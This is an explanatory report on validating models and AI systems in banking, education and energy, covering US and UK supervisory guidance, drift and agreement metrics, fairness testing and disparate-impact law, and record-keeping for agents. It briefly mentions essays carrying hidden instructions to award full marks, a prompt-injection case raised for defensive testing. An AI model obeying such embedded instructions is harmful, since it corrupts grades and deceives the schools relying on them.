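The 2011 guidance, better known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, extended earlier advice, which had concentrated on validation, to the whole life of a model, from development to governance. Regulators told all banks to bring their internal policies into line with it. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion essay in the trade publication American Banker, traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks relied on models that underestimated how badly losses would coincide under stress, and too few people could challenge those models.

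Although the guidance was never binding, its use spread as if it were mandatory. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017, mainly for banks with more than $1 billion in assets. Banks spent heavily on regular validation cycles, documentation and separate validation teams, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019) that SR 11-7 had such a substantial effect on banks that it counted as a "rule" which the Federal Reserve should have sent to Congress for review. GAO accepted that the document was non-binding and decided only that Congress had a right to see it. The American Banker essay therefore goes too far when it takes the decision to mean that SR 11-7 carried full supervisory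 force whatever its label.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The main changes were:

- **Definition.** A model must now be a "complex" quantitative method. The agencies dropped methods based only on mathematical theory.
- **Size of bank.** SR 11-7 addressed all banks, not mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets. A smaller bank with many complex models may still need the new guidance.
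- **Force.** Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, only for breaking the law or for unsafe or unsound practices.
- **AI.** Generative AI and agents are out of scope.
- **Detail.** The agencies cut most of the specific advice on validation. Orrick lists early-warning metrics, checks of computer code and the analysis of overrides (cases where staff overruled the model) among the topics that disappeared.

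The guidance on who should validate models also changed. SR 11-7 generally called for validators who had not built the model and had no stake in its approval. Under SR 26-2, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is "rather than on organizational structure".

The argument for the change is that banks had come to treat advice as a routine obligation. The law firm Davis Polk says the 2011 guidance was widely seen as too prescriptive, yet unclear in important places. Small banks in particular seem to have thought it required more than the agencies intended. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, which could simply confirm earlier work, but the OCC had to clarify in 2025 that it did not require community banks to validate every model annually, according to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

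Delaying a system to validate it also carries risks. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion essay from June, argues that a bank which holds back defensive AI tools for a validation process designed for loan-loss models is more exposed to attackers, who don't validate their own tools. This is persuasive for cybersecurity but much less so for lending, where a three-month delay to a new credit model mostly costs the bank some profit.

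Critics object more to the gap this flexibility leaves than to the flexibility itself. The earlier American Banker essay accepts that SR 11-7 fitted language models badly, but objects to removing it without a replacement. The promise not to criticise also creates a problem for validators inside banks, who often have to tell a profitable department to stop using its model. It helps if they can add that an examiner would object, but they can now say so only if the model's flaws amount to an unsafe practice or a breach of law. It is unknown whether this has weakened validation in practice, since SR 26-2 is less than eight months old.

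The agencies said in April that they would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. They do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026. But examiners had already begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argued that examiners already had some of the tools they needed. The OCC's own examiners have had a framework to work from since November.

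### The British approach

Supervisory statement SS1/23 from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, in force since May 2024, sets out five principles: identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage when a model performs poorly. It applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, which excludes most small banks.

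SS1/23 takes its definition of a model largely from SR 11-7 but widens it to include qualitative as well as numerical output. A language model that summarises a borrower's accounts fits this definition much more easily than the American one. The PRA also asks banks to consider similar controls for important rule-based methods that are not models. These could include the rule that refuses anyone whose debts exceed half their income, which SR 26-2 does not cover.

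| | SR 11-7 (US, 2011–2026) | SR 26-2 (US, since April 2026) | SS1/23 (UK, since May 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | All | Mostly above $30 billion in assets | Those with approved internal capital models |
| Output of a "model" | Quantitative | Quantitative, from a complex method | Quantitative or qualitative |
| Validators | Generally separate from developers and users | Objective, with less stress on structure | Independent |
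| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded | Not excluded |

Like the American documents, SS1/23 sets out expectations rather than rules. But the PRA has not promised to refrain from criticism, and it expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework. A bank with offices in both countries would probably find it simplest to apply its British standard everywhere.

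### A drift check on the credit model

Since the bank must wait a year to see who defaults, it also needs a faster signal. A common one is the population stability index (PSI), which measures how far the mix of applicants has moved since the bank built the model. The bank divides the original scores into bands and compares the share of applicants expected in each band with the actual share:

PSI = sum of (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected)

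Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the bank chose four bands that each held a quarter of applicants, and this quarter's applicants look riskier:

| Score band | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual / expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest | 25% | 30% | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.0091 |
| Fairly risky | 25% | 28% | 0.03 | 0.113 | 0.0034 |
| Fairly safe | 25% | 24% | −0.01 | −0.041 | 0.0004 |
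| Safest | 25% | 18% | −0.07 | −0.329 | 0.0230 |
| **PSI** | | | | | **0.036** |

The products are never negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. By convention, lenders treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable, investigate one between 0.1 and 0.25, and treat anything higher as a major shift. A result of 0.036 would therefore count as stable.

The bank should perhaps look into a shift with a population stability index (PSI) of 0.036. If it refuses everyone in the riskiest band, refusals have risen by a fifth, from 25% to 30% of applicants. The PSI also does not depend on the number of applicants. It would be 0.036 with either 100 or 10,000 new applicants, although chance alone would produce a shift at least this large about a third of the time with 100 and almost never with 10,000.

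The PSI's bigger weakness is that it measures who applies, not whether the predictions are right. If a large local employer closes, the same kinds of people may keep applying with the same scores but default twice as often. The index would be zero even though the model was failing. It also misses movement within a band. And if a bank compares each quarter with the previous one instead of with the original data, the applicant population can change a lot in small steps without the index ever reaching 0.1.

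The index therefore works best as an easy early warning alongside slower checks. A bank can track how many new borrowers miss a payment in their first three months, which reveals a failing model well before the full year ends.

### Why language models are harder to validate

The credit model gives the same score for the same data, changes only when the bank changes it, and makes predictions that the bank can eventually check against actual defaults, whereas a language model may do none of these things.

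A language model's answers can vary because it normally picks each word partly at random. An essay-marking system might give the same essay 14 out of 20 in the morning and 16 in the afternoon. The vendor may also replace the underlying model, which makes earlier test results out of date. Many outputs have no single correct answer. Two summaries of a company's accounts can differ in every sentence and both be good, while a third reads just as well but omits an important debt.

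Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, gave three OpenAI models the same finance and accounting tasks 50 times and collected more than 3.4 million outputs. The models gave almost the same results every time when classifying texts and judging their sentiment, but their results varied more on complex tasks. The models were more consistent than human experts, and combining answers from three to five runs removed much of the variation.

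*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) found that, with randomness set to zero, two small models gave identical outputs in every run on financial tasks, but a much larger open model did so in only 12.5% of runs. The 12.5% figure comes from 16 runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 36%. The result still shows that turning randomness off does not guarantee repeatable answers.

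Newer models now outperform all the models in both studies, so the exact rates matter less than the method, which a bank can repeat on whatever model it uses now. The method tests consistency but not accuracy, so a model that misreads a loan contract the same way 50 times gets a perfect score.

The June essay in American Banker calls traditional validation before deployment "nearly impossible" for tools like these. For a general assistant that staff can ask anything, this may be about right. For a narrow task it seems too pessimistic. A bank that wants a language model to pull income figures out of payslips can:

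1. Collect several hundred real payslips and have two people record the correct figures.
2. Run the model several times on each one and count both the errors and the disagreements between runs.
3. Set the acceptable error rate before looking at the results.
4. Repeat the test whenever the vendor announces a new version, and on a schedule in case it doesn't announce one.

Open-ended answers need a marking scheme and people to apply it. Banks often use a second language model instead of people because it is much cheaper, but someone must then also check the model's marks against human judgement.

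The OCC's framework allows for these difficulties. Morrison Foerster reports that a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to how variable a system is and how often its vendor changes it. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. This is sensible, but it leaves the bank to decide when it has adapted its checks too much.

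Agents add another problem, because one agent's output often becomes the next one's input. If each of five agents in a chain is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent and nobody catches them, the chain is right only about 77% of the time. The bank would miss this if it validated each agent separately, so it has to test the whole chain.

### Trial running in power grids

A grid operator can test a new forecasting tool with little risk by running it beside the existing one for some months. The control room keeps using the existing tool during the test, and the operator then compares both tools' forecasts with actual demand or output. The operator learns within hours whether a forecast was right, whereas a lender has to wait longer to find out whether a loan is repaid.

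A recent example comes from weather forecasting, which predictions of wind and solar power depend on. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts published experimental runs of its AI model, AIFS, from late 2023 and made it operational in February 2025. The centre reported gains of up to 20% over its physics-based model on some measures, but kept that model running alongside AIFS. Each grid operator still has to run its own comparison, because a better weather forecast does not necessarily improve the forecast of load on a particular grid.

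A new forecasting tool can have a lower average error than the old one and still do worse on the days that matter most. In a hypothetical 100-day trial, the old tool's demand forecast is off by 400 megawatts every day. The new tool's is off by 300 megawatts on 98 days and by 2,000 on two stormy days. Its average error is only 334 megawatts, but the operator could run short of reserve power on the stormy days. Operators should therefore compare the worst days separately and, if possible, run the trial through a full winter and summer.

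The switching adviser is harder to test this way. The vendor can let it make silent proposals while engineers restore power as usual, but when the adviser proposes a different sequence, nobody finds out whether it would have worked. The operator can try the proposal in a simulation of the network, but the result is only as reliable as the simulation. Faults are also rare. If the adviser made no dangerous proposals in 60 faults, the true rate of dangerous proposals could still be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence. To get that limit below 0.1%, the operator would need about 3,000 faults without a dangerous proposal, and most of those would have to be simulated or taken from old records.

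### Agreement between human and machine markers

No later outcome shows what mark an essay should have received, so testing companies compare the machine's marks with those of human markers. The simple rate of agreement can be misleading, because a machine can score well on it by giving every essay the same mark regardless of content. If a human marker gives 80 of 100 essays a 3 out of 5, a machine that gives every essay a 3 agrees with the marker 80% of the time.

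The usual measure is therefore quadratic weighted kappa. It compares the disagreements that occurred with those that chance would produce if each marker gave out the same spread of marks:

kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between the marks) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

Quadratic weighted kappa measures how closely two sets of marks agree. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0, so a machine that always awards a 3 gets 0. The measure squares the gap between marks, so a gap of two counts four times as much as a gap of one. *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) recommended a kappa of at least 0.70 between machine and human, and no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans. The comparison with humans matters because teachers often disagree with each other.

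Results for language models are promising but uneven. *Can AI Grade Your Essays?* (Seßler et al., 2025) compared five models with 37 teachers, using ten criteria to assess 20 essays by German pupils in Years 7 and 8. The best model, OpenAI's o1, reached a rank correlation of 0.74 with the teachers' overall scores. The models were better at judging language than content. They also tended to mark generously, which rank correlation does not detect, because adding two marks to every essay leaves the order unchanged. The sample was small and o1 is now an old model, so although 0.74 is a reason for a school to run its own test, the school should not assume it will get the same result.

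High agreement on ordinary essays also does not show that a machine rewards good writing. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, built a program that produced grammatical nonsense full of long words, and automated scoring engines of the time gave it high marks. Language models work differently from those engines, and pupils will look for different tricks. A vendor should test how its system marks an essay that contains an instruction to award full marks.

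A school that wants to check its essay-marking system should have teachers mark a sample of essays without seeing the system's proposed marks. Teachers who see a proposed mark first tend to stay close to it, so their agreement with the system partly reflects its influence on them. The check needs no special expertise: two teachers marking 100 essays blind would show whether the system is about as reliable as a colleague, or at least whether it is much worse.

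### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU will make part of this good practice a legal requirement for high-risk systems. Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to ensure an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. It applies to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027.

The Act requires the provider to state the system's level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. It sets no minimum, and a single figure could hardly suit both a credit model and a switching adviser. The vendor of the essay marker might declare a kappa of 0.78 on essays by 15-year-olds, which a school could compare with the figure for a rival product or with results on its own blind sample. But vendors may choose different metrics and easier essays, so two declared figures may not be comparable until there are common benchmarks, which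 the Act asks the Commission to encourage.

A robust system can handle errors and faults, including those caused by the people and other systems around it. Providers can achieve this with backups or a fail-safe plan. For example, the switching adviser could make no proposal when its sensor readings conflict. Providers must also protect the system against manipulated training data and against inputs designed to cause errors, such as the essay with a hidden instruction.

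Article 15 also covers systems that keep learning during use, whose outputs can distort the data they learn from. A credit model that retrained itself every month would have this problem, because it would learn only from the people it had approved. The provider must remove or reduce the risk of biased outputs feeding back in this way. For the bank, which is both provider and deployer, the random sample of approvals may therefore change from an optional expense to one of the more obvious ways to comply.

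## Testing for unequal treatment of groups

A model can be accurate on average and still make far more mistakes about one group of people, or reject them far more often. Bias tests check for both problems by comparing results between legally protected groups, such as women, disabled people or ethnic minorities.

Discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment, which British and EU law calls direct discrimination, means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. A credit model that subtracted points for being a woman would do this. Disparate impact, or indirect discrimination, occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages one group more than others without sufficient justification. For example, a bank that refuses everyone with less than three years in their current job might exclude more women than men, because more women have recently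 returned from caring for children.

Deleting a protected trait from the data prevents only the crudest disparate treatment. It does little to reduce disparate impact, because other inputs, such as an applicant's neighbourhood or university, carry some of the same information.

Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a bank, school or energy supplier whose rule applies to everyone but puts a protected group at a disadvantage must show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. EU directives set a similar test for ethnic origin and sex in access to services. US federal lending law included a comparable test for decades, until 2026.

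### The federal change in US lending law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau implements it through Regulation B, which for nearly 50 years included an "effects test" for disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from disparate impact. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency dropped it from its bank examinations in July, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation did the same in August, and the National Credit Union Administration did so in September, according to the sources listed in the Senate Banking Committee's *Letter to OCC FDIC NCUA re Disparate Impact Liability*.

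On 22 April 2026 the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B and declared that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to its page on *12 CFR Part 1002*. The bureau had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The rule took effect on 21 July. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, including choosing a neutral rule to keep a group out.

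Two lawsuits challenge the change. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in May with three other plaintiffs, two of which sell fair lending analysis. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and the written arguments run until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

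The government has a serious argument, because ECOA lacks the wording that courts usually rely on to find disparate-impact liability. Consumer Finance Monitor says the Supreme Court may well agree. The plaintiffs can point to five decades in which administrations of both parties read the statute as allowing such liability. Even if the plaintiffs win, ECOA protects a lender that followed an official rule in good faith before a court struck it down.

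Mortgages also fall under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that law in 2015. HUD, the federal housing department, proposed in January 2026 to remove its disparate-impact regulations. Removing them would make such claims harder to frame but would not overturn the Court's decision.

### What the states still enforce

On the day the CFPB published its rule, New York's financial regulator wrote to remind its lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may still be unlawful under state law, according to Orrick's *NYDFS reiterates companies' fair lending obligations under state banking laws* (2026). American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as other states with strict rules.

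New Jersey has unusually detailed rules on disparate impact. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) cover any practice that "actually or predictably" has a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group. Someone can therefore challenge a lending policy after a bank approves it but before the bank uses it to refuse anyone. The challenger needs empirical evidence, such as approval rates by group, and cannot rely on anecdotes alone. Because these rules apply in New Jersey, a bank that uses one credit model nationwide has good reason to test it for disparate impact.

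### The Earnest settlement

Massachusetts used its general consumer protection law to pursue the student lender Earnest, which agreed in July 2025 to pay the state $2.5 million and change its practices. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged in its *Assurance of Discontinuance* that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. Earnest denied breaking the law, and no court ruled on the allegations.

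Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the "cohort default rate", the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. Applicants could lose points because of how other people from their college had repaid, and the state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until June 2023, Earnest also had a "knockout rule" that automatically refused anyone without at least a green card, whatever their ability to repay.

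The state also alleged that Earnest designed a later model partly to replicate its earlier lending decisions, which included arbitrary choices by staff. Such a model can score well in validation that measures agreement with past decisions, because it has learned the staff's habits along with their expertise.

Under the settlement, Earnest must test its models and knockout rules every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must keep the results in an inventory and stop using the cohort default rate and school rankings. Testing knockout rules is useful because SR 26-2 leaves them out. But the settlement doesn't include approval rates by group, so outsiders cannot tell how large the disparities were.

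The state treated the failure to test as an unfair business practice in itself. That part of the case does not depend on the federal effects test, but the allegation about the cohort default rate relied partly on ECOA.

### The adverse impact ratio

The usual first measure of disparate impact in lending is the adverse impact ratio:

adverse impact ratio = approval rate of the group / approval rate of the comparison group

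If the credit model approves 42% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, the ratio of approval rates is 42 / 60 = 0.70. Lenders often look more closely at ratios below 0.80, a rule of thumb from US employment guidelines of 1978. This threshold is not a legal limit in lending. A low ratio also does not prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in income or debts.

The ratio can also mislead. With only 50 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a gap in approval rates as large as 42% against 60% about 7% of the time. And if a bank approves 95% of one group and 99% of the other, the ratio of 0.96 looks reassuring, although the first group is refused five times as often. A bank should therefore compare refusal rates as well as approval rates. It should also compare the interest rates that approved borrowers pay.

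### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

When a model has a disparate impact, the bank can look for another model that would serve its purpose with less disparity. It can remove or replace individual inputs, or retrain the model with different settings or with a penalty for gaps between groups. It then compares each version's accuracy and adverse impact ratio with the original's.

Suppose a new version of the model approves 51% of Black applicants and still approves 60% of white applicants, which raises the ratio of the two rates to 0.85. It ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random reliable borrower 77% of the time, compared with 78% for the original. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that such alternatives are often available, because many models can be about equally accurate overall but make mistakes about different people.

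The main dispute is over how much accuracy a lender must give up. Under one position, an alternative counts only if it is equally effective. New Jersey removed that phrase from its rules, so a lender there may have to accept an alternative that is less efficient or costs more, according to Mayer Brown's *Attention Lenders* (2026). For mortgages, the lender must also prove that no suitable alternative exists. The state's rationale is partly that applicants cannot see how automated systems work. Mayer Brown warns that lenders could face more lawsuits and end up with models that serve their business less well.

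The same dispute ended in deadlock at Upstart, an online lender that had agreed to outside monitoring of its fair lending. Relman Colfax, the law firm monitoring it, wanted the comparison to allow for statistical uncertainty in a model's performance. In the example above, if a different sample of borrowers could easily move either model's accuracy by two percentage points, the bank cannot show that the original is really better. Upstart adopted other recommendations on the search for alternatives but not this one.

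The monitor's approach is sensible for small differences, but it doesn't settle whether a bank should accept a clear loss of accuracy, say five points. Converting accuracy into money may help, because a slightly less accurate model can be more profitable. The alternative approves 90 more of every 1,000 Black applicants. If eight of those 90 default at a cost of $5,000 each and the other 82 bring in $600 each, the bank gains $9,200, provided its other loans perform as before.

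Some critics argue that searching for alternatives is a form of disparate treatment because it means choosing a model for its racial results. Defenders reply that the chosen model does not use race as an input and applies the same formula to every applicant. Courts have not settled the question for lending models, and lenders now face less federal pressure to take the legal risk of searching. CFPB (2024) reported that its examiners were then checking whether lenders had searched for alternatives.

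### Why measures of fairness conflict

Comparing approval rates is only one way to test for unequal treatment. A bank might instead check that a "high-risk" label implies the same chance of default in every group, which statisticians call equal calibration. Or it might check for equal error rates, so that reliable borrowers in each group are equally likely to be wrongly refused. Both criteria seem reasonable, but a model generally cannot meet both if the groups default at different rates.

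In this example, 40 of 100 applicants in group A would default, compared with 20 of 100 in group B. The model is equally calibrated for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high-risk | 60, of whom 36 default | 20, of whom 12 default |
| Labelled low-risk | 40, of whom 4 default | 80, of whom 8 default |
| Default rate among high-risk | 60% | 60% |
| Default rate among low-risk | 10% | 10% |
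| Reliable borrowers wrongly labelled high-risk | 24 of 60 (**40%**) | 8 of 80 (**10%**) |

A reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to get the wrong label as one in group B. The bank could equalise the error rates with a model that catches 80% of defaulters and wrongly flags 20% of reliable borrowers in each group. It would then flag 44 people in group A, of whom 32 (73%) would default, and 32 people in group B, of whom 16 (50%) would default. The label would overstate the risk of group B relative to group A.

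Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that the conflict disappears only if the groups have equal rates or the model predicts perfectly. Better AI can therefore reduce the conflict, but it can't remove it without predicting perfectly.

The choice of measure should depend on who is harmed by a mistake. For software that flags pupils for cheating, the share of honest pupils wrongly flagged matters most. A lender has more reason to care about calibration, because it must set aside money for losses. But it should not treat the groups' default rates as fixed, since some of a group's defaults may result from higher interest it was charged in the past.

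### Language models that judge loan applications

Researchers can test a language model for disparate treatment by giving it two applications that differ only in the applicant's race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen, Price and colleagues took real US mortgage applications and varied the stated race and credit score. At a credit score of 640, the model recommended approval for 95% of white applicants but less than 80% of otherwise identical Black applicants. On average, Black applicants needed a score about 120 points higher to get the same approval rate. Telling the model to avoid bias eliminated the approval gap and narrowed the gap in interest rates.

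By contrast, *Evaluating and Mitigating Language Model Discrimination in Decisions* (Tamkin et al., 2023), an Anthropic study, found that the company's Claude 2 model tended to favour women and non-white people and to disfavour older people when given no corrective instruction. The study tested the model on 70 kinds of decision, including loan approvals, and varied the age, sex and race of the person concerned.

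The direction of the bias differed between these two studies of older models, so a bank has to run the same kind of test on its own system. It should vary names, addresses and writing style as well as stated race, because real applications are more likely to reveal race in those ways. It also has to retest after adding an anti-bias instruction, which may reduce bias in approvals but not in prices.

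### Errors by group in education

The best-known evidence on AI-writing detectors is *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang et al., 2023). It tested seven detectors on 91 essays from an English test for foreign students and 88 essays by American eighth-graders, all written by people. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of the foreign students' essays as AI-generated, but they classified the American essays almost perfectly. A likely reason is that these detectors flagged predictable wording, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary.

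Newer detectors seem much better in this respect. Jiang, Hao and colleagues at the testing organisation ETS built detectors using essays from the GRE, a test for graduate school, and found no evidence of bias against non-native speakers (*Detecting ChatGPT-Generated Essays in a Large-Scale Writing Assessment*, 2024). The detector company Pangram reported the same for its own product that year. Most of this evidence comes from the people who built the detectors, and it is weak evidence about a free tool that a teacher finds online. Even an unbiased detector with a false alarm rate of 1% would wrongly flag 100 of 10,000 human-written essays.

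There is less evidence on exam monitoring. *Racial, Skin Tone, and Sex Disparities in Automated Proctoring Software* (Yoder-Himes et al., 2022) examined 357 students at an American university and found that the software flagged those with darker skin more often, especially women. In the Netherlands, a Black student complained that her university's software struggled to detect her face. The country's human rights institute at first presumed discrimination, but in 2023 it accepted the university's evidence that the software had not disadvantaged her. Good public tests of newer versions are hard to find, so a school should ask the vendor for current error rates by skin tone.

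Dropout prediction shows the conflict between fairness measures in practice. In *Inside the Black Box* (2024), Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues tested models that predict whether American students will complete a degree. Among students who graduated, the models wrongly predicted failure for 19% of Black and 21% of Hispanic students, but only 12% of white and 6% of Asian students. Among those who did not graduate, the models wrongly predicted success for 65% of white students and 33% of Black students. Many struggling white students miss out if colleges use the predictions to offer extra tutoring, while capable Black students suffer if advisers use them to steer students towards easier courses. Standard techniques for reducing bias did not reliably remove the gaps.

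Wisconsin has used such a system in its schools for more than a decade. The Markup reported in 2023 that the system's false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for white pupils. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo et al., 2023) found that the system ranked pupils by risk quite well, but found no evidence that it had raised graduation rates. A school that adopts such a system could therefore label some groups unfairly without helping more pupils graduate.

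Automated marking can also differ by group. Johnson and Zhang (2024), in *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o mark about 13,000 essays by American pupils on a six-point scale. Its marks were on average 0.9 points lower than those of human markers, but 1.1 points lower for Asian American pupils. Adding 0.9 to every mark would correct the overall average but leave Asian American pupils 0.2 points below their human marks on average. A school that runs the blind marking check should also compare the results by group.

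### Energy customers

Published error rates by group are scarce for AI in energy, but the same problems could easily arise. If the switching adviser restores power to the largest number of customers first, rural areas will tend to wait longer, and their residents may be older. A supplier might also use a model to decide which customers in debt to pursue. If the model ranks them by how quickly they are likely to pay, the supplier could put the most pressure on people who cut back on heating to avoid trouble.

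Energy suppliers in Great Britain can test their models using the Priority Services Register, which lists customers who may need extra help because of age, illness or disability. A supplier can check whether its model selects registered customers more often than others with similar debts. The register is voluntary and incomplete, so a good result does not rule out unequal treatment. Some protections apply regardless of a model's output. Since November 2023, for example, Ofgem has barred suppliers from forcibly installing prepayment meters in certain homes, such as those with children under two.

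### Testing for traits an institution may not collect

A lender needs to know applicants' race to calculate an adverse impact ratio by race, but Regulation B forbids lenders to ask, except for mortgages and a few other cases. American lenders therefore often estimate race from surname and address. Suppose that 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and that 3 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in 10,000 of its white residents live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The probability that the applicant is Black is (0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or about 67%.

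These estimates are too unreliable for judging individuals but can reveal patterns across thousands of applications. However, lenders can overstate disparities if they assign each applicant to the most likely group. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen et al., 2019) explains why and proposes weighting applicants by their probability of belonging to each group instead.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special category" data, including ethnic origin, health and religion. Sex and age are not special categories, so a bank can test for unequal treatment by sex or age under the ordinary data protection rules. The original AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems, in narrow circumstances, to use special category data to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. A school, for instance,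 could now use health data to check whether the essay marker marks pupils with dyslexia more harshly.

The use of sensitive data must be strictly necessary. According to Orrick, an organisation must first consider whether non-sensitive or synthetic (artificially generated) data would work instead. If neither would, it must replace names with codes, control access, limit onward sharing and delete the data promptly.

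The duty to test comes from Article 10 of the AI Act, not from the new permission. From December 2027, Article 10 will require providers of stand-alone high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. Their training and test data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The vendor of the essay marker will therefore have to look for bias. A school that never compares marks by group will not breach Article 10, but it may still breach discrimination law.

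## Keeping records from which a decision can be reconstructed

Validation and bias tests measure how a system performs over thousands of cases, but a complaint or an inspection often concerns a single decision. An auditor then asks which version of the system produced that decision, from what input and under whose authority.

For the credit model, the bank can answer if it stored the following for each application:

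- the version of the model, with its code and parameters
- the input data as they stood at that moment, and where each item came from
- the score
- the cut-off and any fixed rules in force, and who approved them
- any change that a member of staff made to the outcome
- the date and time

The bank can easily fail to keep the input data the model used. If it stores only the applicant's name and fetches the credit file again a year later, it gets the file as it stands then. To test its records, the bank can ask someone outside the team to run the stored input through the stored version of the model and check whether the score is the same.

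For the switching adviser, the grid operator needs to keep a record of the sensor readings and network layout at the time of the fault, the proposed sequence, and the switches the engineer operated. A school should store the proposed mark separately from the teacher's final mark. If one overwrites the other, nobody can tell later whether the teacher changed the mark.

### Further records for an agent

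An agent takes several steps to reach a result, and the result shows little about them. Suppose a bank lets an agent refund disputed card fees.

| Record | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The text telling the agent to refund fees of up to $50 | Did the agent break its instructions or follow bad ones? |
| Retrieved documents | The version of the fee policy it looked up | Did an outdated policy cause the refund? |
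| Tool calls, with inputs and results | The order to refund $45 to a particular account, and the payment system's reply | What did the agent actually do? |
| Permissions | The agent's access rights that day | Could it have done more than the bank intended? |
| Approvals | A supervisor's consent to this amount and this account | Did anyone authorise this refund? |

An approval is weak evidence unless it specifies what the person approved. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's own chat window logged a confirmation under an employee's name, but the separate server that issues permissions had no record of one for that recipient and attachment. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's claim. For another email, the firm had lost the server's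 log. Zhao advises calling such a case undecidable and naming the missing record, because a permission may have existed.

The log also needs the inputs to each tool call. In July 2026, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 invented compliance and data-quality cases, running each model three times per case. On average, 94–95% of the runs of a case gave its most common decision, but only 45–52% followed its most common path, meaning the same tools, inputs and results. (With three runs per case, the lowest possible figure is 33%.) In one case, Sonnet 5 searched past incidents using slightly different terms across its three runs. One run found nothing and the other two found a record of 50 similar cases, yet all three ended in the same decision. A log of only the tool names would show these three runs as identical.

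Logging software can lose such details without anyone noticing. Khatchadourian's *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) reports that its test software rewrote some logs with empty tool results. The software also entered an unmarked default decision when it could not find a valid one in a model's answer. In a bank, an auditor could mistake that default for the agent's decision.

### Documentation and logs under the EU AI Act

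From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will require documentation of every stand-alone high-risk system and logs of its use. Under Article 11, the provider must write technical documentation before it sells the system or puts it into service, and must keep it up to date. Small firms may use a simplified form. Article 18 requires the provider to keep this documentation available to the authorities for 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service.

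Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people to spot dangerous situations and substantial changes, and to monitor the system in use. In the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, the Act lists specific items to log, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification, so the vendor of the essay marker has to work out for itself what to record. Technical standards may eventually help, but in September 2026 the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was a final draft and its European counterpart was awaiting approval, according to Zhao.

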